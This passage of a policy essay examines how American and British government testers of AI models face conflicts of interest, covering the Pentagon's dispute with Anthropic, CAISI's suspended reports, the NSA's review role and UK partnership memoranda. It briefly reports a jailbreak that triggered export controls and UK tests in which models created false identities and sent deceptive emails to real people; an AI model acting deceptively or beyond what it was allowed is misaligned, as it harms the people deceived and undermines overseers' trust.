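However, the Pentagon tests for its own purposes, which can conflict with those of a state worried about misuse. For example, in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency saw this as a defect and Anthropic worked to remove it, but to someone worried about biological weapons, a model that refuses questions about pathogens may be working as intended. Military users have a version called Claude Gov, whose monitoring system gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them. A foreign bank would therefore learn little from a good result on Claude Gov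 about the protections on the model it can buy.

A buyer that finds a fault may also want to keep it secret. If a certain kind of image made a model miscount tanks, an enemy who learned of this could exploit it against every unit that relied on the model. The Pentagon would want to tell the developer but not the public. That is sensible, but it doesn't protect an allied army that uses the same model and never hears of the problem. Defence purchases thus add to the routine secrecy that makes an institute's silence hard to interpret.

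Agencies that rely on a model also find it inconvenient to stop using it. On 27 February 2026 Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", but in the same post he gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. The Pentagon later gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. If testers found a fault in a model this deeply embedded, officials would have to choose between using a product they know is faulty and disrupting their own work. They might well prefer the testers to take longer, or to report the problem as one that the developer can fix.

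Officials also have past decisions to defend. By the time of the dispute, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic its clearance, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work and signed the $200 million agreement, all with the company's usage limits in place. A damaging test in late 2025 would have reflected badly on the people who made those decisions. After the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, a favourable test of Claude would have reflected badly on the decision to expel it. The same buyer can therefore have a reason to want lenient testing one year and harsh testing the next, so a state that relies on the results cannot correct for the bias just once.

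Having several suppliers eases some of this pressure. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was right about testing, because an agency with a ready substitute can more easily act on bad news about one model. But a government that buys from nearly every leading developer has a stake in nearly every result. It also has a stake in the reputation of American models as a group, which might make it slow to publish a weakness they all share.

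It is unclear how strongly any of this affects CAISI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, and its tests are separate from the customers' own. A buyer could influence the testers only through the White House, the budget, appointments or shared work on national security. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best available case for checking whether this happens.

### The quarrel over Claude

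Anthropic allowed the Pentagon more uses of its model than it allows ordinary customers. By January 2026 its terms for military users permitted offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

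In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

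In proposing the limits, Anthropic was partly reporting a weakness in its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that they came from the company's "understanding of how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. The admission is more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest, but the company also had principles to defend and a reputation for caution to protect. Still, a buyer concerned only with quality would have wanted to test the claim.

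The Pentagon objected to any supplier having a say in how it used AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide what it needs for national security.

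Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post that forbade companies doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, leaving contractors free to use Claude for other work.

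A supply-chain-risk designation lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Congress created one such power in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The law defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during combat operations, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He added that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

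The Pentagon's case, which does not depend on Michael's tone, is that an army has to know before a battle what its tools will do, and a supplier that reserves the right to object to lawful uses adds uncertainty. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thought that the courts should give more weight to the operational uncertainty. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but the parties went to court over whether it is also a reason to label the supplier a security risk.

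### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026. The California case concerned the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's post. The case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a 2018 procurement security law.

Anthropic won almost completely in California. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the 2010 law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models. According to the evidence, a deployed Claude model is static, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon receives changes only as a new model, which it can test. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining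 argument was that it did not trust the company, and Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors, and that it had found no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that describes the opinion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

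Much of the disagreement is about what testing can establish. Anthropic cannot reach a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it could in principle train the next one to behave differently in some situations. This concern is weak if the Pentagon's evaluations would catch the change. Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why its own testing would miss hidden biases. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box." Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she and Katsas suggested AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify the designation.

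If Rao is right, the problem extends well beyond Anthropic, because the models that the Pentagon put on its classified networks in May are also black boxes. A foreign government that uses American models faces the risk the Pentagon feared, but with less access and fewer testers. Even an impartial institute's published evaluations cannot fully reassure such a government about hidden behaviour.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress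 required. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, one judgment held that the government had broken the law, while another held that it had acted within a different law.

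### Did the dispute reach CAISI?

Officials' concerns about Anthropic probably affected the choice of CAISI's leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out on the Thursday. Its anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a milder account. It reported that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official said only that the department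 had decided to move in a different direction.

The accounts agree that the department selected Burns and replaced him within days, but differ on whether he had started the job. Only the Post's sources say why he was replaced. Later reports that the administration removed him over Anthropic may just repeat the Post, so they add little evidence. The timing fits the Post's version, since the administration was then fighting Anthropic in two courts, but anonymous sources in a political dispute can have their own reasons for talking.

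If the Post's sources are right, the White House objected to Burns because of an association with Anthropic, a company out of favour. Under the accountants' code, recent employment at a company is an obvious source of familiarity and self-interest, so a state relying on CAISI's work might reasonably prefer a director who had never worked for any developer. But that concern applies equally to OpenAI, and the reported objection was only to Anthropic. CAISI staff who had worked at Anthropic, or who might want to publish something good about Claude, could infer that this might count against them too.

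Fall resigned in July after about three months, leaving CAISI without a permanent director, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. No public explanation connects Fall's departure with Anthropic. Whatever its cause, such turnover weakens an institute, because an acting director who also runs a larger agency is poorly placed to resist pressure from a minister.

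There is much less evidence that the dispute affected CAISI's tests. Michael's memo was the government's entire rationale for the designation, and Lin's account of it includes no CAISI evaluation. CAISI also renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic under the Trump administration instead of ending it. But GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic to test what Claude knew about nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. As worded, that instruction would cover tests of Claude, so a boycott meant for purchases could also have interrupted safety work.

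A second confrontation involved the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. In June 2026 the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, citing concerns about their offensive hacking abilities, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The controls in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, from the market. The department lifted the controls by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Trump's New AI "Tsar" Has Already Resigned* (Syzov, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated", though Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described bad personal relations in both episodes.

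The export controls are hard to classify as bias. AISI had found in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so a government with no grudge might also have imposed them. A fair comparison would require knowing how quickly the department acted against a rival's model of similar ability. AISI had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar enough in its simulations to make that comparison worthwhile.

### Severity towards a supplier out of favour

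The dispute shows that the American government will treat a developer severely for reasons other than test results. In seven days the Pentagon went from praising Claude's capabilities to formally finding that its use presented a supply chain risk, although the model had not changed. The designation therefore gives foreign readers almost no evidence of a technical fault. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not change this, because the majority upheld a judgement about what Anthropic might do to a future model and did not find a defect in an existing one.

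The dispute gives less reason to expect biased test results. Hegseth and Trump acted openly, using their own powers, and did not need CAISI's help. A politician who can expel a supplier with a social media post has little reason to distort its benchmark scores. The government also still wanted the product. Within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly already using it. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to measure it accurately, even when the president is denouncing the company that made it.

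The more plausible danger is that developers and government testers will gradually become more careful about what they say, without being told to. Other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic after it publicly declared its model unfit for certain military uses, and they may be slower to volunteer similar findings to a government tester. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which shows how quickly a rival can benefit. Testers at CAISI have seen a director leave within days, reportedly because of a former employer.

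This caution could make CAISI harsher on Anthropic and more lenient towards the companies that replaced it, and either bias would be hard to see in a single report. A state that relies on CAISI's reports could compare how much effort CAISI puts into testing Claude and its rivals, and check whether the wording of the reports changed after February 2026. It could also compare an adverse CAISI report on Claude with AISI's results for the same model, since the British government has no comparable quarrel with Anthropic. If AISI found the same faults, that would be good evidence that they were in the model.

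## When an intelligence agency both uses the models and judges them

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which new AI models are good enough at hacking to need early government attention. Until then CAISI, a civilian body, had been the federal government's main tester of AI models. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps defend American military networks. It already uses at least one of the models it may have to judge.

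### What the order set up

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave three officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for how well a model can hack. The three were the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to share them with the public or with other governments.

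The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other representatives of the Pentagon, which buys the models. The three officials who designed the system had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, while designing it, but the director doesn't have to consult NIST when deciding which models are covered.

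The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead "a significant institutional choice." It pointed out that secret criteria do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer asks the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later than the partners do.

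Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. A commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without a statute to support it. But this provision limits only what officials may do under that part of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models.

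Companies may also lose business if they refuse testing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. This pressure could help testers get access, but a company negotiating over a test may also be thinking about a sale to the same department.

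### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline but would not release the text. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the rules and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which drew on reporting by Politico. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Consulting the companies was sensible, because the scheme is voluntary and they would not submit models to one they disliked.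 But it also meant that three of the companies under review helped shape rules that foreign governments cannot read.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risks" could be broader than the hacking ability the order's benchmark measures. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access, and officials from several agencies would take part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the government wanted models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. Testing a near-final version makes the result more relevant to what customers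 will get, but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, though officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding them, according to The Daily Signal. Nolan noted that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a Chinese company would be unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The exclusion also matters to a relying state, because the secret reviews apply only to closed models, which that state cannot check for itself.

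Attempts to get the framework released have produced little. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records and received 132 pages, but nearly everything of interest was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and there is no sign that the White House had released it by early December.

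Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the rules forbade such sharing during the 30 days, or let American officials decide who qualified, AISI, which now gets early access to American models, could lose time with a model or never receive it. States that read AISI's reports because they have no access themselves would then lose their main alternative to an American judgement.

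### What the NSA wants the models for

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security testing. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA was using or whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one, so his remark does not show that the review programme was working.

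Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Current and former officials said the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSPM-11, the June directive on partnerships with industry, had told defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

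In April, AISI found that Mythos could take over a simulated company network. AISI was describing a danger, but the same ability gives someone at the NSA studying a Chinese network a reason to want the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

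Both roles give the agency a reason to measure models accurately. It could waste months on a model it overestimated, or leave American networks exposed by underestimating one. The NSA is probably also better placed than most testers to measure them, because it has staff who work on well-defended networks. AISI could not tell from its simulation how Mythos would fare against such a network.

Under the order, the government can expect to see a covered model before anyone else outside the company. An agency that wants all the models therefore has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to set the threshold low. This would make it a strict judge, whereas a satisfied customer would be expected to be lenient. A foreign ministry that learned a model was "covered" could not tell how much the label reflected danger and how much it reflected the NSA's wish to have the model.

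The NSA also has its own reason to stay silent. If a public report showed that a model can break into a certain kind of system, China would learn what to repair. The agency might want to withhold such a result even if it bought nothing from the developer and had no wish to protect it.

The hardest case is a flaw in ordinary software. Suppose that during the 30 days a model finds an unknown weakness in a router that governments around the world use. The people defending American networks would want the manufacturer to fix it at once, while those collecting intelligence might prefer to exploit the weakness first. An allied government with the same router would remain exposed until it was fixed.

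There is no public evidence that this has happened under the order, and much of the order favours defence. Trump told the treasury secretary, in consultation with the NSA and others, to set up a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and helps distribute the fixes. American companies and infrastructure operators would clearly benefit, and so would other countries whenever a manufacturer issued a fix to all its customers. But the order does not require anyone to warn other governments, or require the NSA to keep the people who judge models apart from those who use them. Kosiba did promise that humans would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI, but he was talking about compliance with the law, not about separating those roles.

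An NSA judgement would also leave out much of what a foreign bank needs to know. The benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether criminals can get past the protections on the commercial version. AISI tests those protections, but the order does not require the NSA to do so.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the NSA must consult about covered models. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal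 only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The reported reason was a growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report might show attackers which model to use and for what. Published scores could also reveal the government's secret threshold, though the officials are not known to have made this argument. If CAISI published hacking scores of 60 for one model and 70 for another, and the government then treated only the second as covered, anyone could work out roughly where the threshold lay.

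Internal rivalry may also have played a part. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. There is less evidence that the government was protecting American developers, since OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before. But the instruction does show that White House officials can stop CAISI from publishing, whatever their reasons.

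Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and praised its expertise, but asked the two men to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and the many private groups that test models.

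Senator Budd also valued CAISI's reports for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". This argument is less reassuring to a foreign reader. The reports may be accurate and the warnings useful, but Budd defends publication because it helps American companies compete. He is not asking for it to be impartial, and he could be satisfied if CAISI published only on Chinese models.

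That is close to what happened next. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model, nine days after finishing the work. On 23 July it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI on another Chinese model. Both include American models only for comparison. The written findings on Kimi K3 give an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. So the pause either ended within six weeks or never applied to Chinese models, and no public document shows which.

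The reports seem to have stopped again after July. On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House. CAISI still publishes on methods, and on 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a model gives its user. Such guidance helps other countries design tests but does not show how any particular model performed.

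Indecision has delayed CAISI's results before. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release, but the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds. The US government had no supplier to protect in that case, and an unfavourable result would have suited it politically. Indecision, or the office's lack of a permanent head, could also explain the missing reports of late 2026, so their absence does not prove that officials are hiding something about American models.

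### Two models held back

In June the government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only that week. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5 and the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, because a company that cannot check every user's nationality has few ways to obey such a ban except to withdraw the model.

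The trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's protections. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold. The order's own benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called export law a strained fit and noted that the Trump administration had itself withdrawn the rule that would have put model weights on the control list in May 2025.

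Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

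| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Export controls, 12 June | Request to the developer, made public 26 June |
| Timing | Days after Fable 5's release | Before general release |
| Who could still use it | Almost nobody outside Anthropic | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Reported trigger | A jailbreak report from Amazon | Not disclosed |
| Published government test | None known | None known |
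| Lifted | By the end of June | 8 July |

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the two episodes amount to a licensing system, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center slightly overstates its case when it calls the episodes a "stark contradiction" of the June order, since the order barred licensing only under its section on frontier models. But that distinction makes little practical difference to a company that has to wait for the government's approval.

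The GPT-5.6 request makes it harder to explain the export controls purely as a grudge against Anthropic, because OpenAI had to delay its launch even though it was in favour and had an agreement with the Pentagon. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute, according to Defense One, so whoever imposed the controls was not simply serving the government's own users. Still, Anthropic got a legal order after its launch and lost nearly all its users of the two models, while OpenAI got a request in advance and kept its chosen partners. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic, but officials may also have learned from the chaos of the first case to act before the next launch.

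A relying state could not have tested either explanation. Suppose Singapore's digital ministry had wanted to know in late June whether local banks should worry about Fable 5. It could have read AISI's April evaluation, but that covered Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It could have read press reports about Amazon's jailbreak without learning how reliably the method worked or what it unlocked. For GPT-5.6, it had OpenAI's statement, which mentioned the US government's request but not the evidence behind it. When the US government lifted the restrictions, the ministry could not see which tests the models had passed, or whether anyone had changed them. The commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, but his statement concerned the company's promises and included no measurements.

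Britain's AISI disclosed that the two companies' models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests in July. Nolan reported that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and a version of GPT-5.6 for two. The models had created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and switched off important protections, so the figures are little guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. The results still counted against both developers and embarrassed the institute, which published them anyway. Foreign governments learned more about how the two models could behave from this disclosure than from either of Washington's restrictions.

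### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers could practice on the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and Campus Technology accepted that publishing the details could give them a roadmap. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would raise or lower the scores without changing what the models can do elsewhere. If the threshold were public, a developer could aim just below it to avoid review. The NSA may also use what it knows about real networks to design the test, and an adversary who saw the test could infer what the agency knew.

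Secrecy also helps testers get access to the models. A developer who hands over an unreleased model risks losing trade secrets or the model itself, so it would be foolish to do so without a promise of confidentiality. A state that wants dangerous models tested before release should therefore accept that testers will keep quiet about some of them for several weeks.

These arguments are strongest for the test questions and for models not yet on sale. They are much weaker for the framework, which the government has not classified, because rules about who may attend a review or whether a developer can appeal would not help a hacker. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, asked the administration how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified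 answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which look easier to get.

Scores fall somewhere in between. In their Kimi K3 report, AISI and CAISI published how far the model got through a simulated attack, but not instructions for repeating it. They could do the same for an American model once it is on sale. Before then, a foreign intelligence service could use even a bare score to work out which company is most worth stealing from.

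Publication alone would still leave the same agency using the models and judging them. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". This would take the decision away from an agency that wants to use the models, although a civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge the most dangerous abilities. It would also need protection from the White House, which in June silenced CAISI, a civilian body, with an instruction.

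## Partnership agreements, and departments that both promote and test

A civilian tester can still belong to a government that wants a developer's products, investment and goodwill. In 2025 the British government, through its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. DSIT was then AISI's parent department and was also responsible for increasing AI use across the country.

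### Three British memoranda

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February 2025, the two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also listed subjects to take up later, including AI in science, the supply chain for advanced AI, Britain's "future infrastructure", and the use of Anthropic's tools by startups and universities. The memorandum mentions neither a sum of money nor data centres.

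The memorandum discusses AISI in the same section as public services. Anthropic and AISI would continue their joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI, and would work to reduce those risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". That aim is sensible, since few people will use a technology they distrust, but it makes testing part of an effort to spread AI. If a model were found unfit for public use, that would hinder the memorandum's other plans. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the deal and the institute's change of focus as a single story.

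The OpenAI agreement of 21 July 2025 went further. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with a shared wish for "sovereign AI" in Britain, a goal for which the government has since set up an investment fund. Under the section on adoption, OpenAI and DSIT are to look for uses of advanced models across government and business, possibly including justice, education, and defence and security. OpenAI also agrees to help find ways to deliver the government's infrastructure plans and may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government tries to speed up the building of data centres. Under the last section, on security risks, OpenAI may expand its existing partnership with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards.

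One document covers the data centres that the government hopes OpenAI will build, the products it hopes to use, and research into whether OpenAI's models are dangerous. This matters even if nobody intended a bargain. If AISI published a harsh report in the week of a meeting about a Growth Zone, it would create a problem for the officials preparing for the meeting, who worked in the same department as the testers.

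Google DeepMind's agreement followed on 11 December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company may lend engineers to government departments and will work with Google Cloud to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. It will also try to develop a version of Gemini, its main AI model, based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to the company's research tools, and the two sides will support automated laboratories. AISI gets "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises AISI access to any model in its agreement.

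| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Online information and services | Civil service, justice, education, defence and security | Gemini for Government, engineers for departments, a Gemini for schools |
| Investment and data centres | Supply chain and infrastructure, in general terms | Possible role in AI Growth Zones | Automated laboratories, no data centres |
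| AISI's work | Continued joint research | Possible information sharing and joint research | Priority access to models, joint research |
| Legal force | None | None | None |
| Later purchases | No effect intended | No effect intended | No advantage or disadvantage for Google |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

The memoranda all state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts add a clumsy sentence, "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that the government remains free to buy from the company or not. The more careful Google text states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for contracts, and that neither side intends to do anything that could create an "organisational conflict of interest" in a future purchase.

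In procurement, that term covers cases where a company's other work for a buyer gives it an unfair advantage or a motive for biased advice. If Google's engineers helped a department work out what it needed and Google then bid to supply it, rival bidders could fairly complain. The clause is useful for protecting those rivals, but it doesn't protect readers of test reports. None of the three memoranda contains a promise that AISI's findings will stay separate from talks about investment, or that the officials handling those talks will have no say in what AISI publishes.

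### What came of the promises

The work on public services led to an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, which DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot. The assistant will begin by helping people find jobs and training. Anthropic presents the project as building on the memorandum. That connection does not make the choice improper, since the earlier talks may only have shown both sides what was feasible. But the government now has its own service to protect. If AISI found that the public could easily manipulate the model behind the assistant, it would embarrass the officials who chose Anthropic.

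The data centres have gone less well. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), the partners planned to install 8,000 advanced AI chips in north-east England and eventually as many as 31,000. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. The company gave no date for resuming, but said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) that it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

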